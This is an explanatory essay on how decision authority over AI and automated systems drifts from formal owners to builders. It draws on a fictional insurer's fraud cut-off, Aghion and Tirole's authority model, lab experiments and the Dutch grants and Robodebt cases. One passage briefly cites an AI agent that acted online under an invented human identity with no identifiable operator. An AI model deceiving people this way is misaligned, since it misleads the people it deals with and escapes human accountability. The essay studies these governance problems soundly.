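# How responsibility for AI decisions drifts to whoever built the system

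## What it means for responsibility to move to the builder

Organisations usually make a person or body answerable for each important kind of decision. For example, a claims director answers for insurance claims, a credit committee for loans, and a government department for benefits. Once an AI model scores, ranks or settles the cases, the people who design and maintain it influence the results, sometimes more than the person or body formally responsible, and they may be questioned after a failure too. Part of the responsibility has then moved to the system's builders, whether or not anyone intended it to.

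At a fictional insurer, the claims director is responsible under company policy for every decision on suspected fraud. The company receives 10,000 claims a week, far more than its staff could check for fraud, so an in-house data team has built a model that scores each claim from 0 to 100. Claims that score above 80, about 300 a week, go to investigators, who hold back payment for some weeks while they check. The rest go through for payment. When the investigators find fraud, they recommend a refusal, and the director signs it.

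The claims director is the *formal owner* of these decisions, meaning the person or body that the organisation chart, a contract or the law names as answerable. The data team is the *builder*, which is whoever designs, trains, configures or maintains the system. A builder can be an in-house team, as here, or an outside supplier. An organisation that makes an AI model or system is a *developer*, and one that uses it on real cases is a *deployer*. The insurer is both, because its own staff made the model. If it had bought the model from a software company, that company would be the developer and the insurer only the deployer.

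On paper, the director holds a *decision right*, the recognised power to settle a particular question. Economists call this formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. One job title can cover several decision rights. Whether to refuse a claim is one question, and how suspicious a claim must look before the company holds back the money is another. The director settles the first every week with a signature. Company policy gives the director the second as well, but the data team set the threshold at 80.

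### Accountability as a relationship

People use the word *accountability* loosely when they discuss AI, as they did long before in discussions of the European Union. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, called it "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

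Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, including many ombudsmen, cannot formally punish anybody but can still secure redress. Consequences include fines and the damage to a career from having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. For accountability, the consequences need only be possible. Publishing information does not amount to accountability on this definition, since nobody in particular has to examine it. Accountability also differs from control, because a manager controls staff by giving orders in advance, while accountability comes afterwards, when somebody has to explain what they did.

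At the insurer, the actor is the claims director. The forums include the board, the financial regulator, the courts and an ombudsman, an independent official who hears customers' complaints. Suppose a customer with a flooded house waits eight weeks for a payment and complains. The ombudsman asks why the company held the claim back, and the director replies that it scored 84. The ombudsman then asks why it scored 84, and the director does not know. Every element of Bovens's definition is present, including the duty to explain and the possible consequences, but the director can explain almost nothing because it is the data team that knows how the system scores claims.

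The data team answers to its manager, who asks whether the model is accurate and whether the next version will arrive on time. Bovens sorts accountability partly by the aspect of conduct at issue, and no forum ever questions the team about the aspect that matters to the flooded customer, the fair treatment of genuine claimants. The team may well have documented every input to the model on the company's intranet. In Bovens's terms that is transparency, and it falls short of accountability until someone with the standing to object reads the document and asks about it.

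Outsiders also face the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that a forum struggles to establish who did what. Bovens describes four ways of dealing with this. A forum can call the whole insurer to account as a single actor. It can start at the top, with the chief executive, and leave each superior to question the people below, such as the claims director. It can hold any one member answerable for everything, which Bovens thinks suitable only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge individuals on what they actually contributed, whatever their formal position.

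Bovens considers judgement by contribution the most morally adequate method when punishment is at stake. In his example, a fraud case at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, it makes a substantial difference whether someone ordered the secret accounts, condoned the deposits or merely processed data. This method also takes the most work, because the forum has to reconstruct who did what. At the insurer, it is the only one of the four that leads straight to the data scientist who chose 80. A regulator who works down the hierarchy and a regulator who traces contributions could therefore summon different people on the same facts. Some of the disagreement about who is responsible for AI decisions is about which method to use.

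### Deciding, answering and paying

Responsibility includes deciding, answering and paying, and each can move separately. Whoever decides settles the question in practice. Whoever answers is the actor who must explain the decision to a forum. Whoever pays bears *liability*, the legal duty to pay for or repair harm. The actor may have to pay as one of the consequences, but payment often falls on somebody who never has to explain anything, such as an employer. On paper, the claims director decides and answers, and the company pays.

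Suppose that only the deciding moves to the builder. In March the data team retrains the model on newer claims and lowers the cut-off from 80 to 75 because that catches more fraud. The team regards this as tuning and tells nobody outside the team. Referrals rise from 300 to 500 a week. Over a year the company holds back payment on more than 10,000 additional claims, and nobody has asked the director whether the extra fraud caught is worth the extra waiting. The director still signs the refusals and explains them to the board, and the company still pays compensation when a refusal is wrong. The company's policy reads the same in April as it did in February.

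The builder can also end up answering for a decision that someone else still makes. Suppose that the cut-off remains at 80 and that the director, under pressure to save money, orders staff to refuse every claim scoring above 95 without investigation. The data team has warned in writing that about one in five of those claims is genuine. When customers complain, the head of the data team has to explain to the board what went wrong with the algorithm, and loses a bonus. The director made the decision and the company compensates the customers, as the policy provides, but the builder answers to the board in the director's place.

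*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for AI, all identified by earlier researchers. They are many hands, where many people contribute to a harm; "bugs", where harm is treated as an unintended technical error; scapegoating; and ownership without liability, where a party takes the benefits of a system and disclaims its harms. The board that blames the algorithm for the director's order is treating the harm as a bug and using the algorithm as a scapegoat.

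The duty to pay can also move by itself. If the insurer had bought its model, the contract might require the supplier to reimburse any compensation. A software company would then pay for a refusal that it neither ordered nor had to explain.

### Drift and delegation

*Delegation* is a transfer of decisions that someone chose and recorded, while *drift* is a transfer that nobody chose. The lower cut-off in March was drift. With the same staff and software, it could have been delegation if the director had signed a note beforehand letting the data team adjust the cut-off, as long as weekly referrals stayed between 250 and 400 and the team reported each change. The team could then have made small adjustments on its own authority, but the move to 75, with its 500 referrals, would have needed the director's approval.

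Bovens's account of parliamentary government suggests why the record matters. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and accountability runs back up the same chain. Each delegation creates a duty to report to someone. Drift moves the power to decide without creating that duty, so the data team ends up making a decision that no forum will ask it about.

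Many handovers fall between formal delegation and drift. A director who tells the data team in a corridor "you sort the threshold out" has chosen to delegate a decision but has not recorded it. A year later, when the people involved have changed jobs, nobody can say what the permission covered. Drift can also begin with something that seems too minor to need permission. *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an essay from the London School of Innovation, gives the example of a recruitment team that lets a model rank candidates for convenience. Over time, the shortlists come to follow the model's ranking and hiring managers stop challenging it. The essay describes a plausible way for drift to happen, but it has no data to show how common this is.

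A builder's influence is not a fault in itself. Someone has to choose the model's inputs and set a cut-off, and companies hire data scientists because directors cannot make all of those choices themselves. Such influence also predates AI. Before the model existed, the insurer's investigators picked out claims by rules of thumb that they had never shown to the director either. The model at least applies the same rules to all 10,000 claims, and 75 may well have been the better cut-off. The problem in March was that the person with the right to refuse the change never heard of it, and that no forum questions the people who made it. A builder who expected the director to object and kept quiet would be at fault, but one who tuned the model as a routine part of the job has done little wrong. The company has more to explain, because it never said who sets the cut-off.

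The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to land on the front-line operator, even when that person had little control over the system. At the insurer, that would be the investigator who held up the flood claim. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements leave nobody for a forum to hold to account, however hard it tries. They cite an AI agent that acted online under an invented human identity and whose operator could not be identified. Both descriptions mainly concern who is held to account for a decision rather than who makes it, so either can be true of an organisation in which the builder decides. At the insurer, the data team could set the cut-off, the investigator could take the blame, and the ombudsman could still find nobody able to explain the score.

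### Whom organisations name as the owner of AI

Surveys give a rough picture of formal ownership. Pearl Meyer, a consultancy on executive pay and leadership, questioned 108 executives and board members in February and March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 90% of the board members placed responsibility for leading AI with the most senior executives and their direct reports. Among the executives, 32% said the top team as a group is accountable for AI strategy, 27% pointed to individual business leaders, 22% to the level just below the top team and 17% to the functional level. The board members' answer covers both the top team and the level below it, so the comparable figure for executives is 54%, which still leaves a wide gap. The sample is small, however, and five percentage points among the executives represent about five people at most.

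*The rise of AI accountability* (2026), by the standards organisation BSI, reports a 2025 poll of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries. Of the chief executives polled, 31% said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. In a separate data set on 3,000 companies, 40% had board or committee oversight of AI and 12% had a policy on human oversight of AI systems. BSI found "limited evidence" that organisations consistently have clear owners of AI. BSI sells training in AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in reporting this gap.

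Most of these questions concern who owns AI in general, so a company can answer them well and still not know who owns the fraud cut-off. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, is more relevant because it covers accountability for particular uses of AI and their outputs. It had 118 respondents, 19 of them insurers. Among the firms that used AI or planned to, 72% assigned this accountability to executive leadership, 64% to developers and data science teams, and 57% to business users. Most firms named three or more people or bodies, so the 64% that named the builder as accountable on paper mostly named others too. The percentages do not show which of the three groups a regulator would summon, or who would make the final decision on a cut-off.

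For the 2026 edition of their survey, the regulators heard from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of the 105 had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, although the regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit such comparisons. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, which the Bank attributed largely to third-party models.

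## Why the better-informed party ends up deciding

In economic theory, the partial understanding that many firms admitted to the Bank of England is enough to shift a decision to someone else, even when the owner keeps every formal power and nobody breaks a rule. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) argued that real authority depends on who knows what. They built on the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials can control a bureaucracy without owning any of it. An owner can always reverse a builder's decision, but has little reason to when the builder knows far more and the two want roughly the same thing.

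### The model

At the insurer, the claims director is the principal, who holds the formal right to decide, and the data team is the agent, which looks for options and proposes one. Suppose the fraud model is due for an update. The team could build many versions, with different inputs and cut-offs, and at the start they all look alike to both sides. One would suit the director best, perhaps because it delays few genuine claims. Another would suit the team best, perhaps because it catches the most fraud or takes the least work. At least one version would be a disaster for the director, and at least one for the team, so neither would choose without knowing more. They can always keep the current version, which is worth zero to both.

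The director's favourite version is worth B to the director, and the team's favourite is worth b to the team. The congruence parameters α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. The team's favourite gives the director αB on average, and the director's favourite gives the team βb. If α is 0.6, the director gets an average of 60% of B when the team's favourite is chosen.

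Both sides then choose how hard to investigate. The director learns what every version is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The team does the same with probability e. The burden of this effort is g_P(E) for the director and g_A(e) for the team, and both climb more and more steeply as the probability rises. The team recommends a version, and the director chooses.

With probability E, the director knows the options and picks the director's own favourite, whatever the team recommends. With probability (1 − E)e, the director knows nothing and the team knows everything, so the team recommends its own favourite and the director approves it. If neither knows anything, the company keeps the current version. The expected payoffs are therefore:

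Director: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Team: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

An uninformed director is better off approving the team's proposal, because it is worth αB on average, while the current version is worth nothing and a random choice might be the disaster. This is true even if the director knows that the team is recommending what suits the team. Being able to check the team's figures for the proposed version doesn't change this, because those figures contain no information about the better alternatives. The director keeps the formal authority and signs, but the team has the real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

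The reasoning assumes that the team's preferred option never leaves the director worse off than the current version would. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some options would be worse for the director, an uninformed director can still use the formal right to decide by refusing to sign until the team produces evidence that rules those options out. That works only if the director can check the evidence.

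Each side investigates until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

Director: (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

Team: (1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The left side of each line is the benefit of a slightly better chance of knowing, and the right side is the burden of the extra effort. The director investigates less when the team is likely to find something (a high e) and when the team's interests are close to the director's (a high α). The team benefits from its effort only when the director is uninformed, because an informed director ignores the recommendation, so the team investigates less when the director investigates more.

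Ordinary supervision enforces rules that everyone knows in advance. If the company forbids using customers' ethnicity in the model, closer checks will make the team more careful to obey. But when the company gets more involved in choosing among legitimate versions of the model, the team has less reason to search for versions itself.

### A worked example

Suppose B and b both equal 1, and α and β both equal 0.6. Effort costs the director cE²/2 and the team e²/2, where c is higher for a director with less time. These quadratic costs are a simplification, since Aghion and Tirole assume that the marginal cost of effort rises without limit as either side approaches certainty. The two conditions become 1 − 0.6e = cE and 1 − E = e, so E = 0.4/(c − 0.6). A director with time to investigate might have a c of 1.4, and one with too many other duties might have a c of 4.6.

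| | Director with time (c = 1.4) | Overloaded director (c = 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Director knows the options and chooses | 50% | 10% |
| Team's favourite goes through | 25% | 81% |
| Neither knows, and nothing changes | 25% | 9% |
| Team's share of the decisions made | 33% | 89% |
| Value of the decisions to the director | 0.650 | 0.586 |
| Cost of the director's effort | 0.175 | 0.023 |
| Director's net payoff | 0.475 | 0.563 |
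| Team's net payoff | 0.425 | 0.465 |

The team goes from settling a third of the decisions to settling nearly nine in ten, and the director is better off. If the team had kept its chance of knowing at 0.5, overload would have reduced the director's payoff to about 0.35, but the team's extra effort more than offsets that loss. The team gains too, so neither side has a reason to complain.

However, the director gains only by saving effort. The decisions are worth slightly less than before, so shareholders who care only about the quality of decisions would lose a little.

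The result also depends on congruence. With α at 0.2 and the same two values of c, overload still raises the team's share of decisions from 14% to 79%, but the director's payoff falls from 0.378 to 0.240. An owner whose builder wants something quite different loses control in much the same way and is worse off as a result.

### How real authority grows while the formal rights stay put

Overload is the simplest of the causes that Aghion and Tirole identify. When one principal supervises many agents, each hour spent on one team makes it harder to find time for the others. The claims director may oversee a dozen systems, each with its own team, and the fraud model is only one of them. Aghion and Tirole argue that even the best-run firm overloads its managers to some degree. It takes on more subordinates than would be profitable if their behaviour stayed the same, because a manager without time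 cannot interfere, and subordinates who know this work harder. They add in a footnote that a principal would do better to commit to spending time on something else, such as golf, but that subordinates would not believe the commitment.

Urgency shortens the principal's investigation. In the version of the model that includes urgency, a product earns money only until a rival replaces it, so each day of checking costs a day's profit. The shorter the product's life, the sooner the principal stops checking and accepts the proposal, and a principal who trusts the agent enough accepts it without checking at all. If a gang is filing false flood claims and the data team has a new version ready, more false claims get through each day the director spends reading about the new version. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that an agent whose proposal would be rejected if checked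 might submit it late on purpose. A principal who suspected this would check late proposals more carefully.

A director may also approve a team's proposal while believing another option is better. A superior who deals with many subordinates over the years can gain by overruling only the proposals that would do real damage, because teams keep searching for good options if they expect to win the smaller arguments. The director might let a cut-off of 75 stand, for example, despite believing that 78 would be slightly better. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, but an outsider would struggle to tell them apart because the director signs off on the team's number in both cases.

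Several superiors can watch less closely than one. Suppose the claims director and the head of compliance share the benefit of a good decision equally, and each finds investigating as hard as the director did alone (c = 1.4). Each now gains only half as much from knowing the options, and each can hope the other will look. The chance that at least one of them knows the options falls from 50% to about 32%, and the team's share of the decisions rises from a third to about 59%. The effect can reverse if investigating is easy up to a point and then very hard, because a second investigator then raises the chance that someone knows the options by more than free-riding lowers it. If the superiors want different things, one may veto the team's proposal, or the team may play them off against each other.

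Pay has a similar effect. A bonus tied to what the director wants makes the team search harder and the director check less. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s, in which head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and saved its attention for fields such as aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure.

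### Authority on loan

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that all delegated authority inside a firm depends on the boss's restraint. The boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so subordinates' decision rights are "loaned not owned". The boss holds back under an informal bargain, which lasts only while the boss values the subordinates' future effort more than the gain from overturning today's decision. A boss who knows enough to see that a proposal is bad is more tempted to break the bargain.

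Aghion and Tirole allow that a contract or company charter can give an employee an irrevocable right to a particular decision. Baker and his colleagues disagree, arguing that a firm gives up formal authority for good only by selling the unit off. At the insurer, a signed note would let the data team adjust the cut-off within limits. In Baker and his colleagues' view, the director could cancel that note with an email, so the team's authority would still depend on the director's goodwill. Their view fits the ordinary employment relationship better, and it also explains why a builder can lose control of a decision in the week after a scandal.

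### What the builder has reason to keep quiet

The data team often knows things that would make the director's own investigation easier, such as which few of the many possible versions are worth examining. Whether the team gains by sharing this depends on who holds formal authority. While the director holds it, sharing makes the director more likely to choose, which gives the team βb, and less likely to leave the choice to the team, which gives the team b whenever it knows the options. By Aghion and Tirole's result, the team gains from informing the director if β is greater than e, and loses if β is less than e.

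In the worked example, β is 0.6. When the director has time, e is 0.5, and a briefing that raises the director's chance of knowing the options from 50% to 60% raises the team's payoff from 0.425 to 0.440. When the director is overloaded, e is 0.9, and a briefing that raises that chance from 10% to 20% lowers the team's payoff from 0.465 to 0.440. So the same team, with the same interests and without having to lie, would write the briefing for a director with time to read it but not for an overloaded one who badly needs it.

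If the team held the formal right to decide, it would lose nothing by informing the director, who could not overrule it and might supply a good idea when the team had none. So when interests diverge, an independent agent tells the principal more than a subordinate does. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in every extension of the model, such as one in which the agent can hold out for money. The result can also reverse if writing the briefing takes effort. An independent team that already knows what it wants to do may not write one, while a subordinate team whose interests are close to the director's still will.

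### An AI in the model

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the investigating principal with an AI that learns the options with probability E, without effort, and always backs the principal's preferred option. A human agent still investigates with probability e. As the AI improves, the human makes less effort, whoever has the final say. With the quadratic costs and congruence of the worked example, raising E from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the human's e from 0.5 to 0.1 if the AI has the final say, and from 0.7 to 0.46 if the human does. They call this falling "asleep at the wheel". A principal can therefore do better with a less reliable AI, or even one biased against the human's interests, because the human then keeps making an effort.

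At the insurer, the human in this version would be the investigator who works from the scores. Athey and colleagues assume that the AI serves the principal and leave out the people who trained it, though they acknowledge that giving an AI the correct objective is itself a challenge. If the data team chose the objective, what the AI learns about the options serves the team's aims first, and a more capable AI increases the team's influence rather than the director's.

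### Tests in the laboratory

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had students in Zurich play a version of the original model for money. Each pair, a principal and an agent, had to choose either a face-up card that paid both a little or one of 35 face-down cards. One face-down card paid the principal most, another paid the agent most, and the other 33 paid nothing. Players could buy a chance of seeing all the cards, and the player without the right to decide could recommend one. Principals who had not seen the cards followed the recommendation in 94.1% of cases, and agents who had received the right to decide but had not seen the cards did so in 96.5%. Players with the right to decide who had seen the cards nearly always chose the one that paid them most.

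The same principals were reluctant to give up the right to decide. In the two treatments where theory predicted that they would always delegate, they did so in only 35.5% and 42.7% of cases, even though those who delegated earned about 30% and 45% more than those who did not. Being overruled by an agent made them less likely to delegate again. Principals kept the formal right to decide but followed almost any recommendation they could not judge.

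Other results suggest that real authority shifts less than the worked example implies. Players who held the right to decide investigated more than the theory predicts, and their subordinates investigated less. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates made no effort, depending on the treatment. A data team that resents its junior position may likewise know less about the options than its pay and interests would predict.

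Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens's *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes* (2010) tested whether managers stay ignorant on purpose. A worker could pay to learn what three projects were worth, and the manager could pay to see everything the worker learned. When the manager's favourite project paid the worker very little, monitoring cut the share of workers who gathered information from 77% to 17%, and managers monitored only 19% of the time. When it paid the worker well, managers monitored 75% of the time. Managers gave up control where interests clashed most because monitoring would have discouraged workers from gathering information.

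Managers in Amsterdam approved the worker's choice less readily than those in Zurich. Among managers who had not monitored an informed worker, 84% chose the worker's favourite when interests clashed sharply and 57% when they clashed mildly. One likely reason is that a manager who ignored the advice in Amsterdam had an even chance of landing on a better project, whereas a random card in Zurich almost always paid nothing. Similarly, an owner with a tolerable alternative, such as last year's version of the model, is in a stronger position than one who has only the builder's proposal.

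A different problem arises when the worker already has the information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) studied it with 466 participants in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*. The worker always knew which of four possible states was the true one. In three of them, manager and worker wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Workers almost always told the truth in the first three and distorted it in the fourth. Managers often kept the right to decide and relied on what the workers told them. If the insurer's data team behaved the same way, and disagreed with the director only about waiting times, its reports on the model's accuracy would be reliable but its reports on how long genuine claimants wait would not.

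The players in all these experiments knew the possible payoffs, but few directors do. Real authority is harder to study in working organisations, because nobody records it the way a company records signatures. Aghion and Tirole relied on company histories and casual observation, and admitted that systematic evidence was hard to find.

### What the model leaves out

An agent in the model either knows everything about the options or knows nothing, and is never confidently wrong. A data team can be confidently wrong, and an uninformed director would approve its mistake as readily as its best work. In the model, the principal also always sees a proposal and could refuse it. When the data team lowered the cut-off in March, the director never saw a proposal, so the team did not need even uninformed approval. Research on human reviewers addresses the separate question of why people who could examine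 a proposal approve it anyway.

The model's largest omission is harm to third parties. It includes only B and b, the benefits to the principal and the agent, and so leaves out the customer with the flooded house. Suppose customers suffer a fixed amount of harm whenever the team's favourite goes through, and none when the director's choice does. In the worked example, overload raises the chance that the team's favourite goes through from 25% to 81%, while the director gains 0.088 and the team gains 0.040. If the harm each time is above about 0.16, the expected extra harm outweighs the director's gain. Above about 0.23, it outweighs the director's and team's gains combined, even though the arrangement would still suit them both.

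## How technical choices settle policy questions

The lower cut-off in March was one of many choices that never reach the claims director, because the data team makes them while building or adjusting the software. Company policy requires staff to investigate "suspicious" claims. An investigator can apply that rule for years without defining "suspicious", but somebody has to define it before a program can run.

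### Questions that the software has to answer

The data team first has to choose what the model predicts. The director would say fraud, but the company has no reliable list of past frauds, only a list of claims that its investigators recommended refusing. A model trained on that list predicts what investigators would refuse, including their mistakes, and treats every claim that nobody investigated as genuine. The team could count only cases that ended in a conviction, but those are few and unusually serious. It also has to decide whether to label a claim as fraud when the customer really was burgled but added a camera to the list of stolen goods. The director may have firm views on this, but the question comes up as a choice between two database columns.

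The team then has to choose data to stand in for things the company cannot observe, such as a customer's honesty. It might use the number of earlier claims, but that will count against people who have claimed for floods because they live beside a river. Some records will also be incomplete. If the program treats a missing email address as a warning sign, customers who don't use email will wait longer for their money.

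The software also needs rules for exceptions. Suppose an investigator writes to a customer who is in hospital and doesn't reply within 28 days. A person handling the file might hear about the hospital stay from a relative. The software needs an instruction for day 29, which could be to pay, refuse, keep waiting or pass the file to staff. Whatever the team picks becomes the company's policy on customers who don't reply.

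If the company uses a language model to read claim letters, the team also writes a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. "Flag any inconsistency" and "flag inconsistencies that affect the amount payable" would send different customers to the investigators. A supplier's terms of use may limit what the team can write, and somebody may later change the prompt without permission. Even an authorised prompt, short enough to read in a minute, can contain choices that the director has never considered because nobody thought to send it.

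### Where the cut-off lies

The cut-off is the easiest of these choices to analyse, because a short calculation shows the judgement behind it. Suppose the team rebuilds the fraud model to give each claim a probability of fraud. The old scores from 0 to 100 only ranked the claims, but now about 30% of the claims given a probability of 0.3 are fraudulent.

The company can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, or false positive, it holds up a genuine claim at a cost of C_FP. In a miss, or false negative, it pays a fraudulent claim at a cost of C_FN. We assume correct decisions cost nothing.

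Take a claim with probability p of being fraudulent. If the company investigates it, the claim is genuine with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_FP. If the company pays it, the expected cost is pC_FN. Investigating is the cheaper course when

(1 − p)C_FP < pC_FN

Adding pC_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p(C_FP + C_FN). The company should therefore investigate whenever p is above

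t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The best cut-off, t, depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, t is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Suppose that 500 of the week's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the model performs as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 250 | 425 |
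| Frauds missed | 250 | 75 |
| Genuine claims held up | 100 | 1,500 |
| Total cost if each error costs 1 | 350 | 1,575 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1 | 2,350 | 2,175 |

Two companies that weigh errors differently should use different thresholds for the same model on the same claims, such as 0.5 and 0.1. Many software packages default to 0.5. A team that leaves the default alone has set a policy that holding up a flooded family's payment is as bad as paying a fraudster. That may be a reasonable view, but nobody authorized to set policy for the insurer has expressed it.

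Accuracy, the usual measure of a model's quality, doesn't show this tradeoff because it counts every error equally. The model classifies 96.5% of claims correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and about 84% at 0.1, so a team that reports accuracy will recommend 0.5. Accuracy is also a weak test here, since paying all 10,000 claims unread would be 95% accurate. The director needs to know that moving from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 175 more frauds and holds up 1,400 more genuine claims, so eight more customers wait for each extra fraud caught. A director can judge whether that is acceptable without knowing any statistics.

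The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio between the two costs that a cut-off implies. If the old scores had been probabilities, a cut-off of 80 would have meant that one false alarm was as bad as four misses, and a cut-off of 75 that it was as bad as three. By moving from 80 to 75 in March, the team would have reduced the weight on a genuine customer's wait by a quarter while believing that it was tuning a model.

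In practice, a single cut-off for all claims is crude, because missing a £50,000 fraud costs more than missing a £200 one. Staffing may also determine the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.1 would send 1,925 claims a week to investigators who now handle about 300, so whoever sets the investigators' budget may also be setting the cut-off. The company bears most of the loss from a missed fraud, while customers bear most of the harm from a false alarm. A team under orders to save money could count only the investigators' time as C_FP and get a much lower cut-off from the same formula.

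### Dutch student grants

Governments faced these problems long before they used machine learning. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how software took over the award of student grants in the Netherlands.

For decades, officials at the State Student Grants Department decided which applicants were gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much each should get. They knew most of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. When a shopkeeper kept no proper accounts, they estimated the family's income. They could also be arbitrary. They gave a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for an education too. The political scientist Michael Lipsky had called such officials street-level bureaucrats, and argued that their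 daily decisions effectively become public policy.

The department began mechanising its work in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. Printing decisions from a template required fixed categories of decision, which in turn required the same facts about every student. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but "in practice, they merely pressed a button" to accept the result.

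In 1986 a new Student Finance Act specified the assessment process in detail, and a new agency replaced the officials with staff who typed in forms. The computer made and printed each decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. After another reorganisation in about 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, so the typing jobs began to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call this a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build, maintain and link systems and almost nobody handles individual cases.

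Bovens and Zouridis argue that the old officials' discretion passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT specialists who turned the law into software. These people choose definitions, fix the meaning of vague terms and decide how one process feeds into another. Their example is the travel-expenses scheme under the Student Finance Act, where the administrative court did not accept the interpretation the designers had coded. They mention the case only in passing and do not say how many students it affected, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is. But it does show that the designers had made a legal judgement that a court could find wrong. The software applied that judgement to everyone, whereas a caseworker's misreading would have affected only that caseworker's files.

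Nobody chose to give the designers this power. Ministers and administrators approved the changes to the regulations and the spending on computers, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, there was never an explicit debate about whether the transformation was desirable. Responsibility can therefore drift to designers even when somebody has approved every step.

Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reassessed the argument using two of Marlies van Eck's case studies, on child benefit and income tax. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled some 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Discretion had moved further towards developers, and data analysts, a new group, had gained some too. The agency that collects traffic fines had put a small team of developers in a separate building, where they were free to propose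 improvements. The team had no formal decision-making power, but it steered much of the software's development.

In both of van Eck's cases, the decision rules were virtually untraceable. The programs had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process, so an owner could not read them to check which interpretation of the law the software applied. The agencies also reused each other's results. The tax authority's figure for a person's income went into a national database, and other agencies used it to decide on means-tested benefits. A choice about how to calculate income for tax could therefore settle whether someone was entitled to a benefit from another agency.

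Zouridis and colleagues stress that formal authority has not moved, since a minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application or link between systems. They report earlier Dutch research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that frontline staff kept some freedom to interpret cases and that software hid this freedom rather than shifting it to designers. Staff who still enter the data can influence the result by how they enter it. The evidence for a shift to designers comes mainly from a few large Dutch agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of cases. Zouridis and colleagues want more research on how managers and developers deal with each other.

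### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme depended on a choice about which data to use as a proxy for a person's income. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the payments, and its employees devised and built the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed what happened between the two departments.

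Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The tax office knew what employers had paid, but often only as a total for the year. The scheme's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefit for the other half and correctly declared no income. The yearly total is A$26,000, or A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit, and the department would demand money back.

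DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to examine. They could ask employers for exact payments before deciding whether a debt existed. For the new scheme, DHS identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and expected most of the process to run online without staff. Recipients now had to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

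The rule for people who did not reply decided most cases. If a person gave no explanation, the system used the averaged figure and raised a debt. Pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. Some of them had moved house and never received the letter. DHS had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

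In November 2014, before the scheme began, a DSS policy official called the proposal "flawed" because the law required a fortnightly assessment, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. DSS's lawyers were also concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. DHS had chosen to develop the proposal alone, and the inquiry found no evidence that DSS sent it this advice at the time, the Australian legal journal LSJ reported.

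By February 2015, though, DHS knew of DSS's advice that the law would have to change, and its officials reported that advice in a minute to two ministers. The Minister for Social Services agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet contained no reference to averaging or legal risk. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March. The committee had the authority to decide, but a minister who relied on the proposal could not have known that averaging was part of the scheme.

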